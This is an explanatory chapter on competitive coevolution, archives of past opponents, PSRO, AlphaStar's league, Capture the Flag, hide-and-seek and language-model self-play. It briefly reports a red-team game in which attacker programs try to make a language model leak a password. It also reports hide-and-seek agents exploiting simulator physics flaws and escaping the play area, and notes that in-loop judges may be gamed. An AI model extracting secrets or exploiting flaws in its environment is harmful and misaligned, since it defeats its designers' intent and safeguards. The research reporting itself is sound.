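Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring. Even after several rounds against attackers that used it, KataGo had learned to stop only particular versions of it.

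## How can a designer keep the target steady while opponents evolve?

Whether KataGo's retraining counts as progress depends on what the designer wants from a Go program, such as a high average score or no weakness that an opponent can exploit. A solution concept makes this choice explicit by setting a criterion for which agents count as solutions of a contest. The designer can apply that criterion to any set of agents, including some that have died out.

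### Three solution concepts

Different solution concepts can give different answers for the same payoffs. The three players from the discussion of Elo ratings are an example. Player 1 narrowly beats both others, and player 2 easily beats player 3. The table shows how often each player wins, counting a match against itself as 50%.

| Player | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
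| 1 | 50% | 55% | 55% | 53.3% |
| 2 | 45% | 50% | 95% | 63.3% |
| 3 | 45% | 5% | 50% | 33.3% |

If the solution is the player with the best average result, player 2 wins.

Pareto dominance treats each opponent as a separate objective instead of averaging results across opponents. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. The solutions are the agents that no other agent dominates, which together form the Pareto front. Player 1 does better than player 3 against all three opponents, so player 3 is not on the front. Players 1 and 2 are both on it, because each does better than the other against at least one opponent.

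In a symmetric zero-sum game like this one, the Nash equilibrium is the mix that no agent beats on average, here player 1 alone.

Each concept has a drawback. The best average, like a rating, depends on which agents are on the list. A Pareto front can become very large because an agent can stay on it by doing well on a single unusual test. A Nash equilibrium strategy protects against losing but may win less than it could. For example, a tic-tac-toe program that never loses can be an equilibrium strategy even if it never exploits a mistake, although a program that never loses and also exploits mistakes dominates it.

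A designer who chooses the average result as the solution concept also has to keep some opponents in an archive to hold the target steady. In *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) evolved programs that attack or defend a simulated computer network. They chose this solution concept but computed the average against the ten current members of the opposing population, which was also evolving. When both sides evolved, performance fluctuated and had lower peaks than when one side evolved against a fixed opponent.

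### The hall of fame

Rosin and Belew's hall of fame is one of the simplest archives. For a population of hosts, each generation goes as follows:

1. The algorithm scores every host against current parasites and a sample of parasites from the hall.
2. The best hosts reproduce.
3. The algorithm copies the generation's best parasite into the hall.

Parasites in the hall serve only as tests. They don't reproduce, and they never change.

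A host's average score against all members of the hall is a fixed fitness as long as the hall stays the same. The sorting networks X and Y took turns because parasites x and y kept switching between them. If the hall contains both parasites, X and Y each pass one of the two tests, no matter which parasite is currently common. Neither network gains on the other from this part of the score, while a network that passes both tests immediately beats them.

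Many later archives also store the winners of past generations. De Jong, in *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* (2004), points out that such archives select tests for how often they win, when they should select them for what they reveal about the agents they meet. Suppose one parasite beats 60% of the hosts and another beats only 5%, but those 5% pass every other test. The second parasite exposes a flaw that no other test detects, yet the archive never stores it because it never becomes champion.

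Stricter admission rules can prevent regression but may halt progress. Rosin also proposed an algorithm that alternates between the two sides of a game, each time searching for a strategy that beats every stored opponent. With unlimited storage, it never regresses. But in rock-paper-scissors, once the archive for one side holds all three moves, no single move can beat them all, so the search fails. The dominance tournament, which admits a new champion only if it beats all the earlier ones, has the same problem. After admitting rock and then paper, it rejects scissors because scissors loses to rock.

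### The Nash memory

A mix of agents can succeed where any one agent alone would fail. Ficici and Pollack, in *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution* (2003), used this to design an archive, the Nash memory, that guards against forgetting, which is when a population loses a trait it later needs again. One part of the archive holds the agents in the current Nash equilibrium, with the probability of playing each. The other holds agents that used to be in the equilibrium and might return.

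When the search proposes a new agent, the algorithm tests it against the current mix. If the newcomer wins on average, the algorithm computes a new equilibrium from the newcomer, the current mix and the reserve. Agents with a positive probability form the new mix, and the rest go into the reserve. In rock-paper-scissors, this could happen as follows:

| The search finds | Result against the current mix | New mix | Reserve |
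|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | no opponent yet | Rock | empty |
| Paper | wins | Paper | Rock |
| Scissors | wins | one third of each | empty |

Rock returns from the reserve when scissors appear, because it is useful again. Without a reserve, scissors would have replaced paper, rock would later have replaced scissors, and the cycle would have continued. Once the mix contains all three moves in equal proportions, no strategy in the game can beat it.

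The mix never loses on average to any agent in the memory, and the set of agents it is safe against only grows. This guarantee requires an unlimited reserve, since the algorithm may later need an agent it has discarded. It also requires a symmetric game, in which both sides choose from the same strategies. Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis (2006) removed the second requirement in *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* by keeping a separate memory for each side.

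Unlimited storage is harder to provide. Manning (2010), in *Using Resource-Limited Nash Memory to Improve an Othello Evaluation Function*, warned that this requirement might rule out the method for a game as large as Othello, and used a memory with limited resources instead.

### An archive that can't go backwards

De Jong's archive gives a similar guarantee for Pareto dominance. It stores hosts and tests in separate sets, so a host and a test can be different kinds of things, such as a sorting network and a sequence of numbers.

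The main difficulty is deciding what to discard. Suppose the archive contains network X and tests x and y. X passes y and fails x. No network has ever failed test y, so the algorithm discards it as too easy. Then network Y appears, which passes x but fails y. Y does better than X on the only remaining test, so it replaces X. The archive now contains no network that passes y, and no test that would reveal the loss.

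Keeping some of the easier tests doesn't fully solve this. De Jong considered a layered archive in which the best agents form the first layer, the agents they dominate form the second, and so on. He showed that no fixed number of layers is enough. Each new host in a series can pass all the tests still stored plus a new one, and push out the oldest test. Eventually no stored host passes the test that was dropped first.

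His algorithm therefore discards hosts but never tests:

1. Remove every host that another host dominates on the stored tests.
2. Generate new hosts and new tests.
3. Store any new test that is needed to show that a new host is useful. A host is useful if no stored host dominates it and none has exactly the same results.
4. Store the useful hosts and repeat.

Progress here means that once a host in the archive can pass a group of stored tests, the archive will always contain a host that can pass that whole group. It also means that whenever the hosts in the archive change, some host can pass a group of tests that no single host could pass before.

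The first part holds because the algorithm removes a host only if another does at least as well on every stored test. That other host therefore passes every group of tests that the removed one passed. For the second part, if an older host passed every test that a new host passes, it would either match the new host exactly or dominate it, and the algorithm would have rejected the new host.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

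- Every test has two outcomes, pass and fail, and a host always gets the same result on the same test.
- The archive can store an unlimited number of tests.
- The search sometimes produces hosts that are better in some respect, along with tests that show it. The archive can prevent losses, but it can't create improvements.

If there are finitely many possible hosts and tests, and the search has some chance of producing each one, the archive eventually reaches the Pareto front over all possible tests. Until then, the guarantee covers only tests the archive has stored. In Miconi's terms, this is historical progress, which becomes global only in the limit. The guarantee also applies to the archive as a whole, so storing X and Y preserves both abilities, but in separate networks.

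De Jong tested the archive on a problem that made losses likely. Hosts and tests were lists of three numbers. A test compared its highest number with the host's number in the same position. The comparison first rounded all numbers down to a multiple of 0.25, which hid most small improvements. Mutations added between −0.15 and 0.1, so they lowered the numbers on average. Over 50 runs of 10,000 generations, the lowest of a host's three numbers rose steadily with the archive. It fell quickly in the same search without the archive, and also in ordinary competitive coevolution. The experiment tests the mechanism clearly, but on a problem built to need it.

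The number of stored tests grew throughout the runs, while the number of hosts stayed small. De Jong also built a layered version that keeps both sets small. It made sustained progress on the same problem but doesn't have the guarantee.

### How many tests are enough?

A small set of tests can, in principle, replace an enormous one. De Jong and Pollack showed in *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function* (2003) that coevolution can in principle achieve ideal evaluation, which means judging the hosts as all possible tests would.

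Pareto dominance between hosts A and B depends only on whether there is any test that A passes and B fails, and any that B passes and A fails. One example of each is enough, however many others there are. Ten hosts form 90 ordered pairs, so at most 90 such tests are needed to produce the same Pareto front as millions would.

*The challenge of accurate evaluation*, de Jong's summary of this work, gives an example from Nim with two rows, one with one match and one with three. The game's 144 strategies reduce to six first-player and nine second-player strategies that produce different results. Five of those nine opponents are enough to place each first player on a two-dimensional map, and its position there shows its results against all nine.

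Finding those tests is the difficult part. The right 90 tests also depend on the ten hosts, so a new host may require a test the archive doesn't contain.

### Policy-space response oracles

The Nash memory waits for a search method to find something that beats its mix. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, train an agent for exactly that purpose. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and an oracle is any procedure that finds a good response to given opponents. PSRO repeats four steps:

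1. Play the stored agents against one another and record the payoffs in a table.
2. Compute a Nash equilibrium of the table, which says how often to use each agent.
3. Train a new agent against opponents drawn from this mix.
4. Add the new agent to the table.

An agent's opponents and their frequencies stay the same while it trains, so its fitness function changes only between rounds. Starting with rock, PSRO with a perfect oracle would train paper and then scissors, as in the Nash memory example. It would then stop at the equal mix of all three, because no response beats that mix.

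Real oracles aren't perfect. *GANGs* (2017), an early case of learned responses in the Nash memory itself, applies Oliehoek and colleagues' two-sided version to a pair of neural networks, one that produces fake data and one that tries to tell the fakes from real data. In each round, both sides train a new network against the other side's mix. A successor paper, *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018), states that this procedure converges to a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, one that neither side can improve on with the computation it has available. There might still be a stronger opponent that the training method can't find.

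### Digital Red Queen

Digital Red Queen, the Core War system that Kumar and colleagues published in January 2026, uses its archive of earlier champions without computing an equilibrium.

A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes the variations. It receives a short manual for Core War's programming language, an existing program, and instructions to change the program in ways that might improve its performance. It receives no battle results, so selection has to separate the changes that helped from those that didn't.

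Within a round, the system sorts candidate programs into a grid by how many parallel processes they start and how much of the memory they use. A new program replaces another only if both belong in the same cell and the new one scores higher. Programs with unusual behaviour can therefore survive long enough to lead to something better. When Kumar and colleagues put all candidates in one cell, each round produced weaker programs.

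They first ran a single round against each of 294 fixed, human-written programs. Together, the evolved programs defeated or tied 96.3% of these opponents. But the average evolved program defeated or tied only 27.9%, because each had mostly learned to beat the one opponent it trained on.

Kumar and colleagues started their main experiment from 96 different human-written programs and ran many rounds from each. To measure generality, they tested the champions in one-on-one battles against 317 human-written programs and counted the share each defeated or tied. These battles had no effect on selection, so they provided an outside standard. Average generality rose over the rounds. One champion defeated 80% of the human programs and tied another 4%.

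The champions from the 96 runs also became more alike in behaviour. Kumar and colleagues described each champion by its 317 scores and found that these scores varied less between runs in later rounds. But when they converted the champions' source code into numbers that represent its content, the variation between runs stayed about the same. They compare this to convergent evolution, such as insects and mammals evolving eyes independently.

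The convergence is weak. It appears only in statistics over many runs, and the fitted trend implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

Kumar and colleagues tested what the archive contributed by varying the number of previous champions that each new program had to face. With ten instead of one, the number of rock-paper-scissors triples among the champions fell by 77%.

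Generality, however, rose at every history length, even when each program faced only the previous champion, so it didn't require a long memory of opponents. But the runs still had a form of memory, because each round used all the earlier champions as starting material for new programs. A useful piece of code could return even if nothing currently tested for it.

### Why a growing history slows the target

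As the history grows, each new champion changes the objective less. Suppose a program's fitness is its average payoff against all t previous champions. When another champion joins, the new average is

new fitness = (t × old fitness + payoff against the new champion) / (t + 1)

If fitness is the average payoff against all champions so far, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, adding a champion to t earlier ones changes any program's fitness by at most 1/(t + 1). The second champion can change it by up to a half, the tenth by a tenth and the hundredth by 1%. Digital Red Queen puts all the champions in the same battle, so its fitness isn't exactly an average, but Kumar and colleagues make the same argument.

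If the algorithm tests against every past champion, the target moves more slowly as champions accumulate, but it doesn't have to stop. After the first ten champions, ten more make up half of the tests, while after the first 100, it takes another 100 to do so. If the algorithm keeps only the last ten, the target stops slowing down once there are ten, because each new champion then replaces a tenth of the tests.

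Part of the convergence in Digital Red Queen therefore comes from its design. Champions within a run change less from round to round partly because their objective also changes less. The steadier objective can't explain why separate runs became more alike, since each run had its own history of opponents.

A slow target resists cycling, but it also responds slowly to new threats. If an agent beats 99 old champions and loses every game to a new one, its average win rate is still 99%. Li and colleagues give new champions extra weight, which makes the target move faster again. With a Nash equilibrium, an agent that no stored agent can beat immediately gets all the weight in the mix, even if 99 others were stored before it.

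### Missing opponents and the cost of memory

An archive can contain only opponents that the search has produced. For example, choosing differently among KataGo's past versions would probably not have exposed the ring attack. Human-written programs can reveal weaknesses that an archive misses. The strong Core War champion tied or beat 84.5% of these programs but lost to the rest.

Storing agents also takes computation, mainly because they have to play matches. In PSRO, 10 agents form 45 pairs and 100 agents form 4,950. Measuring the generality of one Core War program requires 317 matchups, each averaged over 20 simulations, or 6,340 simulations in all.

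The smallest useful memory is a single reference opponent. Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, score each agent against both the current population and one long-lived "marker", which they replace only when agents meet set criteria. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the final strategies were more than 100 times closer to equilibrium with the marker than without it. In a version with 1,000 moves, they were only about 5% closer, and PSRO's final distance from equilibrium was at most a tenth of the marker method's. One reference opponent is apparently not enough when there are many ways to win.

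PSRO did much worse in the Stag Hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a less valuable hare alone. Shi and colleagues wanted the agents to hunt stag, but under PSRO the average probability of doing so was only 23% over 30 runs. With the marker it was at least 99%, and evolution without a marker did equally well. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria, so a designer who wants the agents to hunt stag has to add that requirement to the Nash equilibrium criterion.

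## What sets the objective in self-play and league training?

Self-play, the method behind KataGo, uses a single agent and its earlier versions. League training uses a population of agents, with different roles and with rules for who meets whom. In both, training adjusts an agent to raise its average result against the opponents it meets:

objective of agent A = Σ_B w_B × (A's average payoff against B)

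Here B ranges over A's opponents, and w_B is the share of A's games played against B. The formula has the same form as frequency-dependent fitness, where the weights are the opponents' shares of the population. In a league, a matchmaking rule sets the weights, so an agent can play most of its games against one player among hundreds. PSRO also sets the weights separately from population shares, but it calculates them from an equilibrium.

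### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019), which plays StarCraft II, is the best-known example of league training. In the game, each player picks one of three races, gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. The payoff is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate strong human players by predicting their actions in 971,000 recorded games. Twelve agents started from these networks and improved by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to better results. From time to time, the system added a frozen copy of an agent to the league as a new player, which no longer learned and served only as an opponent. The league created almost 900 players in 44 days.

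Three of the twelve were main agents, one for each race, and the designers wanted these to be strong in general. The other nine were exploiters. A main exploiter trains to find weaknesses in the current main agents, while a league exploiter trains to find strategies that no player in the league can beat.

| Role | Number | Opponents | When the system freezes a copy | Reset to the imitation network |
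|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | At regular intervals | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, and also their earlier versions if it wins less than 20% of games | When it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit | After every copy |
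| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | When it beats every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit | After a quarter of copies |

Resetting an exploiter restarts its search, which helps it find a different weakness. A frozen copy from before the reset stays in the league, so the main agents keep facing the old attack.

In addition to the reward for winning, all agents received a penalty for departing from the imitation network's play, and in some games the main agents received extra reward for following a build order taken from a human game. The designers added these terms because an agent that explores at random would almost never carry out the thousands of steps that a new strategy needs.

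### How the league draws opponents

If an agent plays all past players equally often, it wastes many games on opponents it almost always beats. AlphaStar's league therefore gives more games to difficult opponents. If x_B is the agent's win rate against player B, then

share of games against B = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C)

where C runs over all the candidate opponents. The usual weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)^k, and a larger k concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Vinyals and colleagues leave k open, but DI-engine, an open-source re-implementation, includes a squared version. With k = 2 and three possible opponents, the games divide as follows:

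| Win rate against the opponent | (1 − x)² | Share of games |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 76% |

At these weights, a small gain against the hardest opponent counts 81 times as much as the same gain against the easiest. If the agent from the previous section always beats the 99 old champions and always loses to the new one, it plays only the new champion, because opponents it always beats get a weight of zero. The rule therefore pushes an agent towards beating everyone in the league, even if that lowers its average win rate somewhat.

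The weights also change as the agent improves, even though the designer's formula stays the same. If the agent's win rate against the hardest opponent rises from 0.1 to 0.5, that opponent's share of the games falls from 76% to 49%, and the share of the opponent it already beat half the time rises to 49%.

An agent can also waste games on opponents it almost never beats, for the same reason that populations disengage. Main exploiters and struggling main agents therefore use f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents at about their own level. This weighting would give the three opponents in the table 21%, 58% and 21% of the games.

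### What each part of the league contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the league in a simplified setting with one map and one race. They measured the main agents' strength with Elo ratings, setting the rating of a bot that never acts to 0.

| Agents in the league | Elo rating of the main agents |
|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 |
| Main agents and both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 |

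On this scale, the total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about three games in four. But the test opponents included early league exploiters from the full training run, and this may have favoured agents that had trained against similar players.

Another test varied how the main agents chose their opponents. Agents trained by pure self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost the same as those trained with a mixture of self-play and weighted past opponents (1,540), but they forgot more. Averaged over training, they won 46% of games against the past version they did worst against, compared with about 70% for the methods that kept playing old opponents. The rating doesn't show this difference because it measures average strength.

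The human games mattered even more. Without any human data, the rating was 149, well below the 418 of the easiest built-in bot in the comparison.

The final AlphaStar agents played anonymously on the game's official online ladder and placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. The agents trained only to imitate humans placed above 84%. Anonymity kept opponents from studying AlphaStar over many games, so the ranking doesn't show how well it would do against someone who looked for its weaknesses.

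Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in the league. About 3,000,000 included at least one exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Exploiters made up most of the learning agents, which explains part of the difference. Newer main agents also consistently beat older ones, so the main agents nearly formed a simple ranking.

AlphaStar's main exploiters did worse as training went on, probably because the main agents had fewer weaknesses that they could find. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* describes exploiters that train towards specific goals and are much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's.

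### Learning and selection

If five agents always play rock and five always play paper, selection removes rock players and copies paper players. Gradient training instead turns each rock player into a paper player through small changes to its parameters that improve its results. Either process can produce ten paper players, so counting strategies isn't enough to tell which one occurred.

Selection alone can only spread agents that already exist, and each copy inherits all its parent's traits, including those that had nothing to do with winning. Gradient training can produce behaviour that no agent had before, but the improvement stays in the agent that learned it.

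AlphaStar relied almost entirely on gradient training. Each agent learned from its own games, and no agent inherited what another had learned during league training. A reset exploiter restarted from the imitation network rather than a copy of a more successful agent. The system copied agents into the league, but never used those copies as starting points for new agents.

The matchmaking was closer to selection. A frozen player that often beat a main agent got more games against it, and one that always lost got none. Winning increased a player's influence on training without increasing its number of copies.

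In Kumar and colleagues' Digital Red Queen experiments, by contrast, adaptation came from selection, because the language model that wrote the programs never changed.

### Capture the Flag

DeepMind combined both processes in an earlier project. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two tried to take each other's flag and carry it back to their own base, on maps that changed every game.

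A game lasts five minutes and includes thousands of actions, so it is hard to tell from the final result which actions helped. Agents that learned only from wins and losses didn't improve. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own internal rewards for 13 kinds of game event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, which sends the opponent back to base.

Gradient training changed an agent's network so that it collected more internal reward. Selection, which Jaderberg and colleagues call population-based training, changed the rewards themselves:

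1. The system periodically compared an agent with another from the population and estimated its chance of winning from their Elo ratings.
2. If that chance was below a set threshold, the losing agent copied the better agent's network, internal rewards and learning settings.
3. Each copied reward or setting then had a 5% chance of changing, usually by 20% up or down.
4. The agent trained for at least 1,000 games before it could change its rewards and settings again.

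The designers fixed the goal of winning and the list of events, but not how much each event was worth. An internal reward scheme spread if agents using it beat other members of the population, so its fitness was frequency-dependent. For example, a large penalty for losing the flag might help more in a population of skilled attackers than in one where nobody can find the flag.

The rewards changed during training. Early on, agents placed a high value on picking up the opponents' flag. Later this value fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty when opponents captured a flag both doubled. Agents often followed their teammates midway through training but mostly stopped later, and they defended their own base more towards the end.

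These trends don't prove that every change in the rewards was useful. Losing agents copied the network and the rewards together, so a poor reward could spread because it belonged to an agent with a good network. Agents with hand-tuned rewards levelled off below strong human players. The full system did much better, but it also had a different network design.

A pair of trained agents captured 16 more flags per game, on average, than a pair of human players. Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional game testers to look for weaknesses in the agents. On one fixed map, the testers worked out the agents' preferred routes and won consistently after six hours. On maps that changed every game, they won only 25% of games after twelve hours of practice. As with KataGo, opponents from outside the training population found a weakness, but here it depended on knowing the map.

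### Autocurricula

In machine learning, a curriculum is a series of tasks that guides an agent's learning, often from easy to hard. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) use "autocurriculum" for a series of challenges that comes from other learners. In their example from Go, a player who places black stones alone and tries to surround as much of the board as possible soon finds the best solution, which is to line the edge. If another player adds white stones, every improvement by one side gives the other a new problem.

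Leibo and colleagues define a challenge as a change in the value of one way of acting relative to others. This corresponds to a change in the fitness gap between two types. A contest whose payoff is the difference in strength never creates a challenge, because the gap between two types is the same against every opponent.

An autocurriculum can make agents explore without any reward for exploring. An agent that only tries to win has to change its play when its opponents learn to beat it. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". They also warn that an autocurriculum can repeat the same challenges, as in rock-paper-scissors.

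Selection can also contribute to an autocurriculum. Leibo and colleagues give the example of Malthusian reinforcement learning, in which groups of learning agents grow in proportion to their success. If resources are limited, this growth increases competition, and successful groups have to adapt again.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a long autocurriculum observed in a simulated game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move objects and lock them in place. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

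After that, at each moment, the hiders got a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite. Agents also lost 10 for going too far outside the play area, and got no reward for using boxes or ramps.

| New strategy | Games played so far |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
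| Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | About 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them | About 110 million |
| Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building a shelter | Later |

Baker and colleagues had expected progress to end when the hiders locked the ramps. But the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker on top of a box could grab it and ride it forward. OpenAI acknowledged it hadn't known that its environment supported some of the strategies. Agents also exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics, and some hiders left the play area behind a shield of boxes.

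The same reward favoured building shelters at one stage and riding boxes at another. The simulator flaw that made box riding possible was there from the start, but it became useful to seekers only after hiders had learned to build shelters and lock the ramps.

In the main experiments, all the agents shared one network, and gradient training updated it from games against itself, without selection. The objective still changed because each update also changed the opponents.

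The designers' choices had a large effect on how far the agents progressed. All six stages appeared when the walls, rooms and starting positions were random, but only two appeared when there were no walls and everything else was fixed. Baker and colleagues think this environment is unlikely to produce more than six stages.

The researchers also tested whether the skills learned in hide-and-seek helped with other tasks. Agents that had played the game learned faster and did better on three of five tests than agents trained from scratch or rewarded for exploring. But on tests of handling objects, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as later ones, even though the later agents' strategies were more complex.

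### What happens when the other side doesn't learn?

In *Co-Evolving Complexity*, Hill (2025) tested how much of this development depends on a learning opponent. In his game, four defenders protect one end of a board, and an attacker creates enemy units at the other. The attacker chooses each unit's speed, health, damage and other properties, and stronger units require more energy. The attacker wins if a unit crosses the board or a defender dies.

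Hill counted how often each side used two recognisable tactics after 500 games of training. Attackers could flank, threatening both sides of the board at once, or send units in tandem, with a tough unit shielding a more dangerous one. Defenders could spread out to cover several threats or focus their fire on one.

| Tactic | Both sides learn | Only the side using it learns | Neither side learns |
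|---|---|---|---|
| Flanking | 94.0% of games | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| Tandem units | 98.2% | 21.2% | 6.7% |
| Spreading out | 92.6% | 13.2% | 0.8% |
| Focusing fire | 81.4% | 9.3% | 0.5% |

When only one side learned and its opponent acted at random, development largely stalled because simple play was enough. Defenders survived for 216 steps on average against a random attacker, compared with 83 against one that learned. An attacker needed only 14 steps to beat random defenders.

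The results show that a good opponent matters, but not that it has to keep adapting, because a random opponent is both weak and unchanging. Hill could have separated these two factors by freezing a skilled opponent partway through training. Zaman and colleagues similarly froze their parasites and found that they had less effect than coevolving ones.

### Self-play with language models

StarCraft II and Capture the Flag have built-in rules for who wins, but designers who apply self-play to language models often have to supply a way to check whether an answer is right.

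In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) kept the rules of a game but used a language model to write the players. In Car Tag, one program steers a pursuer and another steers an evader. The model receives the programs and their results and writes new versions. The model doesn't change, so all the improvement is in the code.

The most successful of their three methods also used selection. A new program joined the archive if it differed enough from the stored ones. Otherwise, it replaced the most similar stored program if it scored better. The language model classified programs as different enough or not, so its classifications helped determine which strategies survived. Programs from this method and from a simpler one that kept only one player per side surpassed strong human-designed strategies.

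Dharna and colleagues also used their methods for attacker–defender safety tests in a game called Gandalf. An attacker tries to make a language model reveal a secret password, and a defender adds code to stop the leak. The password provides a fixed test of whether an attack worked. Attackers broke through six increasingly strong levels of defence, and the system could then patch the weaknesses it had found. These patches improve the protection around the model without retraining it. The tests don't show whether attack and defence would keep improving in a longer contest. The designer of such a contest also has to reward helpful answers, because a defence that refuses every request never reveals the password.

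Other systems train the language model itself. In R-Zero, from 2025, one copy of a model sets questions and another tries to answer them. The question-setter gets the most reward for questions that leave the solver uncertain, and it loses reward for repeating itself. Like Cartlidge and Bullock's moderate parasites, it does not score highest by making every test impossible.

R-Zero has no outside check on the answers. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes it as ungrounded, because the model produces both the questions and the answers. The designer fixes the reward formulas, but nothing in the loop corrects a mistake that the model makes consistently. Related systems keep different things fixed:

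- Absolute Zero sets programming problems and runs Python code to check the answers.
- SPICE takes its questions and answers from a large collection of documents.
- R-Few adds a small number of human-written examples to R-Zero and trains on questions of medium difficulty.

Even when rewarded for uncertainty, a question-setter can keep returning to one kind of question that confuses the solver. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) introduces Prism, a system designed to prevent this. The researchers compared Prism with R-Zero by training the solvers in the same way and changing only the question-setter's reward and starting point. They ran both for four rounds, too few to show whether gains would continue indefinitely.

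*Dr. Zero* (2026) gives clearer evidence of a limit. It trains question-setters and solvers on information-search tasks, so the material they search provides an outside source of information. Solvers with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters both peaked within about 50 training steps. The first round brought substantial gains, results in the second depended on model size, and later rounds added little or nothing, so performance levelled off but did not collapse.

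*J-Zero* (2026) also includes the judge in the loop, alongside the question-setter and solver. If the judge changes too, a rising score could mean that the answers have improved or that the judge has become easier to satisfy, and a test outside the loop would be needed to distinguish the two.

### Who sets what?

| Part of the process | What the designer sets | What the agents determine |
|---|---|---|
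| Payoff rule | What counts as winning, or how to check an answer | Usually nothing, but Capture the Flag agents evolved their internal rewards, and a judge in the loop can change how it scores |
| Matchmaking | The weighting formula and the share of games for each group of opponents | The win rates in the formula, and so who plays whom |
| Roles | The number of main agents and exploiters, or of question-setters and solvers | Which weaknesses an exploiter finds or which questions a question-setter asks |
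| Copying | The thresholds, time limits and size of random changes | Which agents pass the thresholds and, in Capture the Flag, whose network and rewards spread |
| Stopping | The training time or number of rounds | Whether progress ends earlier |
| Strategies rewarded | The possible actions, the simulated world and any human examples | Which of the possible strategies work against the current opponents |

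## Is selection by coevolving opponents natural selection?

In artificial selection, as *The Origin of Species* describes it, breeders choose which animals or plants reproduce. In natural selection, the environment determines which do. Competitive coevolution doesn't quite fit either description. AlphaStar's designers wrote the league's rules, but each agent's environment consisted largely of other agents that were changing too.

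### Extrinsic and intrinsic adaptation

Researchers still use the distinction Norman Packard proposed in 1989 between extrinsic and intrinsic adaptation. In a passage that Miconi quotes, Packard calls adaptation extrinsic if it relies on a fitness function, specified in advance, that assigns a number to every possible individual. Adaptation is intrinsic if a population changes in response to interactions among its members, without such a function. His example of intrinsic adaptation is the biosphere, where each organism adapts to surroundings that include the other organisms it meets.

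Selection is clearly extrinsic when sorting programs are evolved on a fixed set of lists. Contests are harder to classify. In chess, no function can score a player alone, because the player's average result depends on the opponents, but the designer still decided that checkmate wins.

In *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, Channon and Damper (2000) equate extrinsic adaptation with artificial selection and intrinsic adaptation with natural selection. In their usage, artificial selection imposes a criterion that serves some purpose outside the system, while natural selection relies only on the system's own dynamics.

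*Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) classifies evaluation, reproduction and variation separately. Each is intrinsic if the system's own components carry it out, or extrinsic if the programmer supplies special machinery for it. Every artificial system so far has had such machinery for at least some of these processes, so the difference is one of degree.

### Sims's block contest

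The best-known borderline case is an experiment that Karl Sims published in 1994. Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, along with the circuits that controlled their muscles. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds of simulated time to gain control of it. If d₁ and d₂ were their final distances from the cube, the first creature's score was

f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

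If a creature ended one unit from the cube and its opponent ended three units away, the creature scored 1.5 and the opponent scored 0.5. A creature could therefore raise its score by getting closer to the cube or by keeping its opponent away. Some creatures rolled or crawled to the cube, some pushed the opponent aside, and others covered the cube with their bodies.

Most runs had two species. Each creature fought once per generation, against the best member of the other species from the generation before. Each species therefore affected selection in the other only through one individual, its champion. If most members used a certain strategy but the champion didn't, that strategy had no effect on the other species' scores.

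Thomas Ray, a biologist who also built evolving systems, included Sims's experiment in a table comparing synthetic evolution systems. In *Natural Selection*, Ray (1996) left the entry blank for systems with a fixed external fitness function and marked an X where selection depended only on the ability to survive and reproduce. Sims's contest got a P, for "partial natural selection", because the goal of possessing the block was fixed but a creature's ability to achieve it depended on its opponents.

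In a companion page, *Karl Sims*, Ray describes the competitor's form as an evolving part of the fitness landscape, so that much of the fitness function was "outside of the specification of the system". Ray doesn't say this of Sims's other experiments, which selected similar creatures for set tasks such as swimming fast. In a 1997 version of the page, Ray adds that the contest gave evolution more room for creativity.

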